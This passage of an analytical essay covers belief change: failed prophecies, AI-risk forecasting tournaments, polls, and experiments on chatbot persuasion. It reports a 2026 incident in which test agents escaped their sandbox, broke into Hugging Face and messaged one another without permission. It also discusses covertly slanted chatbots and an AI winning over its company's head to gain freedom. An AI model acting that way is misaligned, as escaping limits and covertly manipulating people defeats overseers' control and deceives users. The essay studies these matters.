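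Some psychologists have thought that a shattering event can strengthen the belief it contradicts, the opposite of what step 1 suggests. Their most famous example comes from *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago, believed that extraterrestrials had told her a great flood would devastate North America on 21 December 1954 and flying saucers would rescue her followers beforehand. The three psychologists and several paid observers joined the group, pretending to believe.

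No saucers came. Early on the morning of the 21st, Martin reported a new message that the flood had been called off because the group had spread so much light. According to the book, followers who had avoided publicity now rushed to tell the newspapers, and most of them kept their faith. Festinger and his colleagues explained this by cognitive dissonance. They argued that people who had given up a great deal for the prophecy could not bear to think it false, and that winning converts would reassure them it was true.

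*Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”* (Kelly, 2025) uses newly unsealed archives to argue that the book's central claims are false and that the researchers who wrote it knew this. The group had sought converts well before December. Charles Laughead, a doctor and one of its leading members, had sent out two press releases, and lost his job at a university health centre after trying to convert student patients. After the prophecy failed, Martin recanted, the group broke up and the message about the light disappeared. The researchers had interfered with what they were observing. They made up psychic messages, and Riecken, who had posed as a spiritual authority, later admitted having "precipitated" the climax.

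Kelly's evidence damages the book, but it doesn't establish that the missing saucers destroyed the group's beliefs. Even by the book's account, Martin left Chicago because people were threatening to put her in a mental hospital, and the Laugheads had to fight for custody of their children. These pressures gave them good reasons to recant, whatever they believed. Kelly also notes that some of Martin's followers stayed in the wider world of UFO believers. This needn't be irrational, because the absence of a flood on 21 December is nearly conclusive evidence against that prediction but much weaker evidence against visitors from space.

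Later studies of other groups mostly did not find the rush for converts that the book describes. Members of a Pentecostal group kept their beliefs after the apocalypse they had predicted did not happen, but they didn't try harder to spread them. A Baha'i group became smaller and less enthusiastic after its prediction failed, and Jehovah's Witnesses made less effort to win converts after theirs did. Scholars of religion have often listed groups that survived a failed prophecy, but Kelly points out that survivors are easier to find than groups that vanished. Two of five supposed survivors in one influential review had fallen apart immediately.

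Experiments on corrections rarely find a backfire effect either, and its best-known real-life example is in doubt. There is now little evidence that people commonly become more convinced when facts contradict their beliefs. They can still explain the facts away and keep their beliefs, which is all that Stein Lubrano's argument about political beliefs requires.

### What a better study would need

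Most conversion research relies on what converts say afterwards, and converts interpret their past through their new beliefs. Someone who feels that she was lost and has now been found tends to remember her earlier years as miserable and the meeting that changed her as a turning point. Snow and Phillips suspected that converts had suffered no more than other people before converting but were more inclined to search their past for signs of suffering. Greil and Rudy would trust a convert's memory of moving to San Francisco in a particular year more than her memory of being unhappy there.

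The lack of a comparison group is an equally serious problem. Suppose 80% of converts report a personal crisis in the two years before they joined. If 75% of similar people who never joined would report one too, then learning that someone has had a crisis should hardly change our estimate of whether she will convert, since the Bayes factor is only 1.07. In a study of Catholic Pentecostals that Greil and Rudy describe, many members reported high levels of stress, but so did a matched sample of Catholics outside the movement.

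Marc Galanter studied people while they attended a Unification Church workshop, so he could measure their state of mind at the time and compare those who joined with those who didn't. The attendees scored lower on well-being than a matched group of non-members, which supports the idea that unhappiness plays a part in conversion. Those who joined had fewer ties outside the church than those who dropped out.

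A study of political conversion could use the same approach on a larger scale. To distinguish sudden changes from gradual ones, researchers would have to question people before any event that might change their views, and then every few weeks instead of every few years. They would record what people expected, so that they could work out how much an event surprised each person without relying on memory. They would also need to ask about friendships and the arguments people had heard, and to keep following those who experienced the same event and didn't change their views.

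Such a study would have to be very large. If 1% of people make a lasting change on a question within two years, a panel the size of Lee and Mutz's would contain about 14 of them, and a panel of 10,000 would contain only 100. Researchers could find more changes in a panel of the same size by recruiting people who are likely to face a shock soon, such as members of a party whose leader is about to stand trial.

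Researchers can't randomly choose who has a gay son or whose leader goes to prison, but after such an event they can do so for who is invited to talk it over, and with whom. If people who have experienced the event change their minds only when they also have the conversation, neither the event nor the argument would have been enough alone.

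## Experts and forecasters on AI risk: argument compared with events

The debate over whether AI could wipe out humanity comes fairly close to a study that conversion research lacks, one that compares the effects of argument and surprising events on belief. In 2022 and 2023, researchers recorded what forecasters and AI experts believed, had them argue for weeks or months, and asked them again. AI systems then did several things that most of these people had thought unlikely. Beliefs about the same question have therefore been exposed to both organised argument and surprising events, although mostly in different people.

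### Months of organised argument

The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, finishing a month before the release of ChatGPT. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, people with outstanding records of predicting world events over a year or two. The others were mostly experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics or climate change. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them with fellow superforecasters or fellow experts, then joined mixed teams, and finally read another team's reasoning. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the tournament rewarded accurate forecasts and written reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

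Few of the experts and forecasters changed their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median superforecaster's final estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38%, and the median AI expert's was 3%. One piece of evidence with a Bayes factor of about 8 would have raised the superforecasters' estimate to the experts', and the engine failure in the invented ferry town had a larger Bayes factor than that. Yet the participants exchanged millions of words without closing the gap. The incentives may have been weak on this question, because a correct prediction of extinction could never be rewarded.

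The institute then ran a smaller, more intensive version in April and May 2023, with 11 experts who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. Over eight weeks the participants read background material, argued online and talked on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant spent 31. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025) is the journal version of the study.

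| Group | Chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned (11 people) | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptics (11 people) | 0.10% | 0.12% |

Many participants said that even these small changes had nothing to do with the arguments they had heard. Each group could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to be the explanation. But the organisers had chosen people who disagreed strongly, and whom the existing arguments had therefore already failed to persuade. The result is weaker evidence about people hearing those arguments for the first time.

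The groups disagreed much less about the distant future. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or widespread misery within the next thousand years. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how soon AI could do such damage and how well societies would resist it.

### What each side said would change its mind

The Forecasting Research Institute also asked participants for cruxes, meaning possible observations by 2030 that would change their estimates. One of the best was whether an independent testing organisation such as METR would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics mostly found theoretical arguments for AI risk unpersuasive, but said that a real demonstration of dangerous abilities would affect their views. The concerned participants said they would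 worry less if years of progress went by without such a demonstration.

Even so, the participants expected the answer to this question to close only about 5% of the gap between them. Arithmetic partly explains this for the sceptics. Someone who puts the risk at 0.12% can move to 20% only after seeing evidence to which she gave a probability of 0.6% or less, so she can't name a likely observation that would change her mind that much. By the same arithmetic, the concerned participants could in principle have named an outcome with a probability of up to 80% that would bring them down to the sceptics' level. They didn't, presumably because they were worried about systems more powerful than any they expected by 2030, and a few uneventful years would be little evidence about those.

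The two groups' best cruxes also differed. The concerned group's were mostly about research into making AI do what its designers intend, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AI systems seeking power. Evidence that settled one group's doubts would often not have changed the other group's views.

### Who forecast AI progress better

By 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that experts and superforecasters had both underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. The last column of the table divides the experts' probability by the superforecasters'.

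| What happened | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Scores on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Scores on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

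If we treat the two groups' forecasts as rival theories of how fast AI would improve, each ratio is a Bayes factor favouring the experts. Their product is about 65, but this overstates the evidence because all four results reflect the same rapid progress.

The data don't show that the experts were also right about extinction. Across all scored questions, the superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and neither group's members individually beat a simple rule that nothing would change. Accuracy had almost no correlation with views on long-term risk. A person can also have separate reasons for expecting slow progress and for thinking extinction unlikely. In that case, an AI's gold medal in mathematics refutes only the first belief. The follow-up scored old forecasts, so it doesn't show whether the wrong ones led anyone to change their estimate of the danger.

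People concerned about AI risk have made errors in the other direction. AI 2027, a scenario published in 2025, described AI taking over AI research and becoming superintelligent within about two years. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the pace they predicted. They later revised that figure to 75%.

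### Changes of mind in 2026

Lifland and Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, publishes its forecasts every few months with reasons for each change, so readers can see which evidence changed the group's views. It forecasts milestones such as an "automated coder", an AI that a company would choose to keep over all its human programmers.

| 2026 | New evidence | Change in the forecast |
|---|---|---|
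| April | Faster measured progress in coding, and impressive new models | Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
| August | New ways to estimate progress | Dates "slightly shorter" |
| November | A METR report on the AI company Anthropic | All now think AI will probably surpass the best human AI researchers in 2027 |

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) describes the April change, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes the August one. The biggest change came from a document in which METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) call this the biggest influence on their new forecasts. They calculated that AI had sped up progress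 by a factor of 1.7, and even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of that by November.

So the large shift in the forecasters' beliefs followed evidence that was statistically very surprising, as probability theory requires. But the forecasters learned of this evidence by reading a report, and the change the report described had built up over months inside a company.

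Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, complains that these updates were overdue, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already described their own acceleration in public. The complaint is fair for forecasters who took the companies at their word. Those who suspected the companies of exaggerating could reasonably have waited, because a company that sells AI might announce an acceleration even if there was none, while METR had less to gain by confirming one.

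The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel publicly changed sides at about the same time. Earlier in 2026, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. He attributes the change to three months of debating the question with people and watching AI's progress in mathematics. In 2024 the models could barely solve problems from a high-school competition, and in autumn 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem, among the most famous in mathematics, in 88 hours.

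A mathematical proof is evidence about AI research only if an argument connects the two. Patel argues that AI is now very good at well-defined problems whose answers are easy to check, and that AI research consists largely of such problems, because a company only needs to know whether a new training method works. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Patel quotes, looked at the same mathematics and emphasised how little evidence there is that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields.

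This is a single self-report, and Patel may not know how much the debates and the mathematics each contributed, since they came together. Thomas Larsen, one of the people who helped with the essay, had also worked on AI 2027. Patel added a new argument rather than giving up an old belief because of events. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) still maintains that today's models learn too poorly to automate all office work, but it argues that AI research may not need that kind of learning.

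*Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) is another self-report from one person. Häggström writes that recent events had begun to shorten his AI timelines and that a podcast interview with the safety researcher Paul Christiano shortened them further.

Other well-informed people saw the same events and changed their views less. In a conversation published in late November (Patel 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*), the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that AI would improve explosively and surpass every human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Those estimates differ by a Bayes factor of about 4, compared with about 200 between the two groups of 2023. The smaller gap doesn't show that views converged, because the people and the question are both different.

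### The Hugging Face incident and public opinion

Few members of the public read METR's reports, so a public failure is a better test of how events affect their beliefs. In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks escaped the isolated system they were working in and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Muncaster (2026), in *OpenAI*, reports that more than 700 agents took part, according to METR, and that agents with no permission to communicate had sent one another over 70,000 messages. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot".

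The break-in at a software company had no obvious effect on the one poll question asked both before and after it. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from 30 March, found that a growing number of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. Six months later, the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 53% held this view and 34% expected more good than harm, and described the result as little changed. But the question is a poor test of the break-in's effect, because it is about people's day-to-day lives, which the break-in hardly touched, and because a brief jump in August could have disappeared by the end of September.

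The same September poll found 73% of Americans concerned that AI could threaten human survival, but there is no March figure to compare it with. YouGov has asked a similar question since at least April 2023, when 46% of the 20,810 Americans it surveyed were concerned about AI ending the human race (YouGov, 2023). YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* shows that by September 2026 concern had risen from 42% to 61% among liberals but barely changed among conservatives, from 45% to 44%. Concern was already rising in YouGov's polls during 2025, so the incident can't explain all of the increase. The issue has started to divide Americans politically, and on guns and climate change that kind of division has been accompanied by weak or opposite responses to events.

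### The dispute over warning shots

Some people who worry about AI think a warning shot, meaning a visible AI failure that frightens people but falls short of catastrophe, could do what argument has not. The polls give this idea some support. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a survey from just before the incident in which 27% of American voters thought human extinction from AI likely, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. These voters already believe the danger exists but lack a reason to attend to it. Research on focusing events suggests that a sudden, visceral event can draw attention.

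The essayist Gwern Branwen has objected that people conclude, rather than observe, that an event was a warning shot. By definition the disaster didn't happen, so one person can see a warning where another sees a minor fault that engineers have since fixed.

Reactions to the Hugging Face incident fit this objection well. Cris Thomas, a security advocate whom Muncaster quotes, blamed the people who designed the experiment and kept it running. *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives* (Higgins, 2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to restrict the agents properly and that frightened commentators had accepted the industry's own account of how powerful its products are. *Hugging Face incident charged up interest in agentic AI, say pros* (Tredger, 2026) reports that some security professionals thought the incident had not dampened enthusiasm for AI agents at all. In Quinnipiac's September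 poll, 52% of Americans were more worried about humans using AI to do harm, and 33% were more worried about autonomous agents.

Two rational people can update by different amounts after the same incident. Suppose they agree on every fact about it, and both initially think there is a 20% chance that advanced AI will be very hard to control. One thinks an incident like this had a 60% chance of happening if AI will be that hard to control and a 10% chance if not. That is a Bayes factor of 6, which should raise this person's estimate to 60%. The other agrees with the 60% figure but thinks careless testing would probably have produced the incident anyway, and so puts its chance at 50% even if AI will not be that hard to control. The Bayes factor is then 1.2, which should raise this person's estimate only to 23%.

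More serious harm would remove some of the ambiguity, since nobody could dismiss a failure that killed hundreds of people as a minor fault. People could still argue over whether to blame the AI or the company that ran it.

One remedy is to agree beforehand on what would count as evidence, which was the point of asking for cruxes in 2023. The sceptics said then that real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would affect their views, and the incident in which hundreds of agents broke out of a test and into another company looks like such a demonstration. But the agents were trying to complete the tasks they had been set, which is different from seeking power or resisting shutdown, so a sceptic could honestly say that the incident doesn't meet the criterion.

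Lifland and colleagues had less room for that, because they had published a model that assigned a low probability to METR's finding. Within days of the report's release, they could see that their model had been wrong. Most Americans had made no such forecast before July, so what they learned from the incident probably depended on which arguments about AI they had already accepted, or on whose explanation they heard first.

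## Whether text-based AI persuasion has a ceiling

The forecasters who changed their minds in 2026 did so largely by reading, so text can substantially change the beliefs of well-informed people. Step 3 of the four-step reasoning, that AI persuasion by text has a ceiling, could still be true of most people. There could be a limit on how much one conversation changes their beliefs, how long the change lasts, how much AI-written persuasion they read, or how much they change their behavior after saying they have changed their minds.

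Small effects under present conditions aren't enough to establish Step 3, which requires a limit on how persuasive AI-written text can be. The effects may be small for reasons that could change. A 200-seat ferry might sail half empty only because nobody knows the timetable, which a poster would fix.

### Movement in one conversation

Some limits on persuasion are arithmetic. A person who already rates their agreement with a policy at 90 out of 100 can't move up by more than 10 points. An audience that correctly allows for the persuader's motives can't be persuaded more often than the p/t bound permits, though that bound fails when people misjudge how the message came about.

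Chatbots don't seem to have been near any other limit in 2025, because better technique still made them substantially more persuasive. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, the journal version of the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, reports that training for persuasion raised the effect by as much as 51% and better instructions by as much as 27%.

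Robb Willer, a Stanford sociologist who began studying AI persuasion before ChatGPT existed, thinks persuasion is closer to its ceiling than to its floor. As 虎嗅网 summarises his argument, people have studied persuasion for thousands of years and may already be about as persuadable as they will ever be. This is a judgement rather than a measurement, and it is based on human persuaders, none of whom could supply facts as fast as an AI.

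If persuasion depends on the quantity of facts, reading speed could limit it. Someone who reads 250 words a minute can take in at most 3,500 words in a 14-minute conversation, however fast the AI writes. But that limit would apply to a single conversation, and people can have more than one.

### Video against text

In 2021, Chloe Wittenberg and colleagues compared political videos with written versions of the same content. People were more likely to believe that something had really happened if they had watched it, but the videos changed their attitudes only slightly more than the text did. If text were what limited persuasion, as the four-step reasoning implies, the videos should have been much more persuasive.

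Chen and colleagues, in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, compared a chatbot with a video that they chose because it had worked unusually well in earlier research. In the three-minute video, a teacher talks about excellent students who couldn't afford college because of their immigration status. Of the 5,198 participants, some watched the video and others exchanged typed messages with the chatbot. Support for letting such students pay the lower tuition charged to state residents rose by about 13 percentage points with either method. On a five-point index of three related policies, the chatbot moved people by 0.36 points and the video by 0.35. Five weeks later, the shifts were 0.21 and 0.20.

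The video was no more persuasive than the chatbot at first, and its effect didn't last any better. The comparison doesn't isolate the medium, because the teacher had first-hand experience and the chatbot could answer objections. It may also understate how persuasive chatbots can be. The researchers told theirs to build rapport and show vulnerability, as canvassers do, but later trials found that facts work better. Their chatbot also wrote a median of 258 words per conversation, fewer than the AI in the contest with debaters wrote in an average message.

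### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

All of those people had agreed to sit through the message. In the field experiment reported in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Yamil Velez, Julian Nikolovski and Joshua Kalla tested what happens when a chatbot has to wait for an opportunity to persuade. They built a chatbot service similar to commercial ones, with web search, file uploads and a voice mode, and emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. Fewer than one in a thousand enrolled, although the researchers paid participants.

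Participants first used the service for four weeks so they would become familiar with it and come to trust it. The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups. For eight weeks, 1,106 people used an ordinary chatbot. Another 632 used the same chatbot and then, in the final survey, had one conversation with an AI that openly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular, unconditional government payment to everyone.

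The other 1,422 participants had a chatbot with a secret instruction to argue against their view of basic income. When a conversation touched on something like jobs, taxes or automation, the chatbot was to work in a sentence or two of argument, at most once per conversation. Everyone earned $4 for each week in which they held at least ten conversations, on any subject they liked.

The researchers expected nearly everyone in the covert group to come across basic income, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added an economics story to every participant's daily news summary and suggested conversations about money on the home page. By the end, 60% of the covert group had seen the chatbot mention basic income, but some of these mentions were too even-handed to count as arguments. Only 44% had a conversation in which the chatbot argued its assigned side, and the average was 1.2 such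 conversations per person over the eight weeks.

| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitude | 0.034 SD | 0.36 SD |
| The same shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Extra support in a hypothetical vote | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Typical number of words about basic income per conversation | 54 | 212 |
| Increase in the feeling that the AI was trying to persuade | 0.13 SD | 1.55 SD |

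The covert shift of 0.034 SD is barely distinguishable from zero, and the 1 percentage point change isn't distinguishable from zero. The open conversation moved similar people about ten times as far on the same issue.

### Why the covert chatbot did so little

The people who never encountered an argument explain only part of the shortfall. About half of those who took the final survey did encounter one. If they had moved as far as people did in the open conversation, the covert group as a whole would have moved by about 0.18 SD, five times what it actually moved. Velez and colleagues estimate that the people the chatbot reached moved by only 0.068 SD.

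Low exposure therefore limited the effect in two ways. Half of the people never got the message, and the rest got only a few sentences of it in the middle of a conversation about something else. Some of them had weeks to forget it. The estimated effect on people reached was about twice as large, 0.14 SD, among those whose conversations had given the chatbot an opening in the 24 hours before the survey. That comparison is only suggestive, because the researchers made it after seeing the data and people weren't randomly assigned to have recent openings.

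A pilot on the same service supports this explanation. In July the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. They secretly told the chatbot to argue to a randomly chosen group that social media is good for mental health, and to give the others a balanced account. The instruction to argue moved attitudes by 0.17 SD, so a covert instruction can work reasonably well when the topic is certain to come up.

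One result is only weak evidence that repeated conversations don't persuade people more. The researchers used each person's earlier conversations to predict how many openings they would give the chatbot. The third of people with the most predicted openings had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest, but they were no more persuaded. If the effect grew in proportion to the number of conversations, the gap between those two groups would be about 0.03 SD, too small for the trial to detect reliably.

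Users noticed even this restrained version. They rated it as more biased than the ordinary chatbot and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it, although they didn't send it fewer messages. A company that wanted a larger effect would have to make the chatbot argue more often or at greater length, and more users would notice. Outsiders could also notice by asking a chatbot the same questions every week and comparing its answers.

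### What the trial leaves open

The trial covered a single issue, and the researchers chose one on which opinions should be easy to change, because few politicians talk about basic income and few voters have a settled view of it. Basic income also comes up easily in conversation, since economic problems featured in 1.8% of conversations on the service, against 0.3% for immigration and 0.04% for abortion. On most issues that decide elections, a covert chatbot would probably have fewer chances to raise the subject and face firmer opinions. The payments also led people to have more conversations than they might have had otherwise.

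Other features of the trial made persuasion harder than it would be for a determined company. The researchers changed only the chatbot's written instructions and didn't train it to persuade. Participants knew they were in a study and might see persuasive material. They had used the chatbot for about a month before it began to argue, while some people have used the same commercial chatbot for years.

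A limitation of the eight-week trial is that it hardly tested the effect of repetition. Participants averaged 1.2 persuasive conversations each, so most heard the case once or not at all. Weekly surveys found no sign of the effect building up, but for most of that time participants had had very few conversations whose effects could accumulate.

### How long the shifts last

Velez and colleagues had planned another survey four weeks after the last one but cancelled it because the first effect was so small. In their social media pilot, the shift of 0.17 SD fell to 0.10 after three weeks and to 0.03 after nine weeks, when it could have been due to chance. But people who had talked with the slanted chatbot were also less likely to think that scientists agree social media is harmful, and more than half of that difference remained after eight weeks. A belief about what scientists think may last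 longer than an attitude because fewer things in daily life affect it.

In the controlled trials too, most of the change in people's views on policy questions faded within months. But a campaign can time its conversations for the last week before a vote, and a chatbot that people consult every day could in principle keep reminding them of the message, much as the continuing war in Ukraine kept reminding Finns why they had wanted to join NATO. Repetition might not work, since voters get bored and the other side can reply. Still, the fading of an effect after one conversation isn't evidence of a limit on what repeated conversations could do.

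### From one conversation to an electorate

These quantities can be combined in a rough formula:

effect on the population = reach × immediate shift × persistence

Suppose a country will vote on basic income three weeks after the persuasion stops. The table shows how much each of three methods would change the share of all voters who support the persuader's side.

| Method | Reach | Immediate shift among people reached | Persistence | Effect on the vote |
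|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text messages that invite voters to chat | 0.26% | 21 points | 60% | 0.03 points |
| A covertly slanted chatbot that a third of voters use | 17% | 2 points | 60% | 0.2 points |
| A chatbot that argues at length with everyone who asks it about the vote | 10% | 21 points | 60% | 1.3 points |

The reach of the text messages comes from a 2026 midterm campaign that Tadepalli describes. Only 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied to its chatbot, and 10% to 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. The calculation uses the middle of that range and assumes that only these people get the full effect. For the covert chatbot, the reach is a third of voters multiplied by the 51% whom the field trial reached, and the shift is the trial's 1-point shift divided by 51%. The 60% persistence comes from the social media pilot.

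The other inputs are assumptions, including the invented figures for the third of voters who use the chatbot and the 10% who ask about the vote. The calculation also assumes that people who choose to talk to the chatbot are as easy to persuade as paid participants, that nobody argues back and that nobody passes the message on. The covert row is especially uncertain because the trial estimated an effect of 1 point, but the true effect could easily be 0 or 3.

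Even so, the limit in the first row doesn't depend on the shakier numbers. A persuader who permanently converted every one of those people would gain at most 0.26 points, because skill in argument can't make up for the people who never reply. In the third row, the voters bring up the subject themselves, so skill matters a lot. Among ten million voters, 1.3 points is 130,000 votes.

In the last week of September 2026, about 0.5% of American conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude were about elections or voting, and about 0.01% included a request for a voting recommendation, according to Anthropic figures cited by Velez and colleagues. The share of people who have such conversations can be higher, because one person may have many conversations. In the field trial, the chatbot mentioned basic income in only 3.4% of the covert group's conversations, and those mentions reached 60% of the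 group. However, the people who discuss elections with a chatbot are probably the most interested in politics, and their minds tend to be the hardest to change.

Finding enough people willing to talk to a chatbot is a bigger obstacle than money. Chen and colleagues estimated in 2025 that a chatbot campaign would cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, including the cost of recruiting people to talk to it, compared with $100 for ordinary campaign methods. If that price held, 20,000 votes would cost roughly $1 million to $1.5 million. The researchers doubted that a campaign could find enough willing people to spend much more.

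### What people do

Surveys that ask about hypothetical votes don't measure actual voting, so the best evidence that chatbots change behaviour is still the finding that the AI outperformed professional canvassers at fundraising. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, thinks the researchers overstate that result, because people were giving away fractions of a pound and might treat a real donation differently.

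虎嗅网 mentions an experiment in which an AI quietly recommended one of two books and 68% of people chose it. If half would have picked that book anyway, the recommendation changed the choice of about 18 people in every 100. That is a big effect for a covert nudge, far bigger than the effect on basic income. But these people were already choosing a book and presumably had no strong feelings about which one, so the AI didn't have to raise the subject or overcome an opinion.

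The experiments hardly tested whether chatbots can persuade people to do things that take much effort or sacrifice, so they don't establish that chatbots can influence only easier actions. An ethics board would be unlikely to let researchers try to talk people into leaving their jobs, for example.

### Persuasion outside the laboratory

Simon argues that persuading people is easier than getting their attention or changing a view they already hold. He thinks these bottlenecks will limit AI persuasion for the foreseeable future, with both good and bad effects.

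Tadepalli makes a similar case from real-world evidence. Every campaign and intelligence agency can use these models, so if the laboratory results carried over, we should be able to see the effects. In the 2026 midterms, campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated adverts. Republicans spent about 90% of that but lost badly, and Democrats beat their polls by about four points in key races. OpenAI's first report on covert foreign influence operations that used ChatGPT covered five operations. Some had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying, and none of the five scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such efforts spread.

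The AI-made adverts are weak evidence about chatbots, since adverts barely moved voters before AI either. We also don't know how Republicans would have done without them. The influence operations are better evidence, but OpenAI published that report in 2024, and the operations that get caught may be the clumsy ones. The 1.7% reply rate is the most relevant of Tadepalli's figures, and it measures exposure.

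AI persuasion has succeeded at least once outside a survey. Linch describes how researchers in Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on the Reddit forum Change My View, where they changed minds more often than about 98% of human users did. The accounts also lied freely, with one posing as a rape victim and another as a trauma counsellor. Many people condemned the study as unethical, but Linch thinks the deception made it more realistic, because anyone using AI to seize power would also lie. The result also fits Simon's argument, because people on this forum have already given the persuader their attention.

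Linch, who writes for the research organisation Forethought, defines persuasion broadly enough to include building relationships, founding movements and deceiving people. In *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* (2026), Linch places the AI models of mid-2026 between professional and peak human level in the laboratory, but between the median person and the median professional in the real world. One reason for the lower estimate is that people who persuade for a living seem to have taken up AI no faster than other office workers, whereas software engineers, whose work AI does well, took it up very fast. The comparison is sensible, but it rests on an impression rather than a measurement, and a profession can be slow to adopt a tool that works.

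Linch is still worried. In this view, superhuman persuasion could just mean being considerably better at politics than Bill Clinton, or at diplomacy than Zhou Enlai, and wouldn't need to resemble hypnosis. An AI might also change what people believe about one another. If each general in an army comes to believe that the other generals support a coup, each may decide to support it too, which would make the belief true.

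### Deals, and people who matter more than voters

Binder (2026) argues in *Persuasion as Market Making* that the easiest way to persuade people to act is to find an action that really is in their interests and show them the evidence. For example, as Democratic leader in the US Senate, Lyndon Johnson found out which committee seats senators wanted and treated all 203 seats as possible trades. He arranged swaps that left senators better off and in his debt, even though many of them disliked and distrusted him. Binder thinks a sufficiently intelligent AI could do the same for far more people and would be superhumanly persuasive because it could find better deals.

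If Binder is right, the effect of text on attitudes is the wrong thing to measure. Johnson's colleagues did what he wanted without changing their opinion of him or, necessarily, of the bill. Reaching people would also be easier, because they seek out someone who solves their problems. Each person could gain from a deal while all of them lose from the resulting concentration of power. But this argument extrapolates from one historical case to systems that don't exist yet. It also depends on the AI having something to offer, as Johnson did with his office, votes to trade and access to campaign money. Binder grants that competing AIs might keep one another's share of the gains small, but doubts that the competition would last.

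Other people who worry about AI reply to the exposure argument by pointing out that power isn't spread evenly. An AI trying to gain more freedom wouldn't have to persuade an electorate if it could win over the head of the company that built it. Reach in the formula above would then be 100% from the start, because that person talks to the AI every day. Similarly, if a board of nine is split four to four over whether to release a model, a modest push on the undecided ninth member decides the vote.

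Experiments on survey panels can't settle whether this would work, because a chief executive has more to lose than a survey participant and has advisers whose job is to disagree. The p/t bound also protects an alert decision-maker who starts out strongly opposed. But people who run AI companies may well be inclined to think their own AI is trustworthy, in which case the bound protects them much less.

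People who make this argument also point to long relationships, in which some users have developed delusions over months of conversation with a chatbot and damaged their lives by acting on them. Such cases suggest that text can have drastic effects on some people, who may have been unusually vulnerable to begin with. The evidence on ordinary users is limited. In the field trial, trust in the chatbot rose slightly over the first month, from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale. The covert persuasion seemed to work better on people who trusted the chatbot (0.060 SD) than on people who didn't (0.021 SD), but that difference could easily be due to chance.

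In 2020, before chatbots could argue well, Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote AI 2027, imagined chatbots with millions of daily users that somebody could retrain to promote an ideology, and AI coaches that would tell a human persuader what to say next. Kokotajlo expected these tools and the defences against them to improve gradually, and put only a 5% chance on the problem being more important than AI alignment. Chatbots now have millions of daily users, but some of the rest looks less impressive so far. Kokotajlo expected data about what works on each type of person to help a great deal, but personal information has added little in experiments, and AI coaching improved elite debaters by only about a point.

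### Whether any of the limits is fixed

If today's models had reached a fixed limit on how far a conversation can move people, stronger models should do no better than weaker ones. Before the field trial, its researchers tested their two models in open conversations about basic income. DeepSeek V3.2 moved people by 0.56 SD and Claude Sonnet 5 by 0.82 SD. This difference suggests that progress has not stopped, though it may be slow and each further gain may be harder to achieve than the last.

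Low exposure has limited persuasion more than anything else, and exposure is also the easiest of the four factors to change. Velez and colleagues nearly doubled it in three weeks by adding a news story and some suggested topics to an app. It will probably rise on its own if people take more of their questions to chatbots.

Step 3 is nearly true for a campaign that has to text strangers and hope they reply. Even then, the limit comes from having to ask for people's attention, which a persuader using a film or a canvasser would also have to do.

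## Staged and fabricated events

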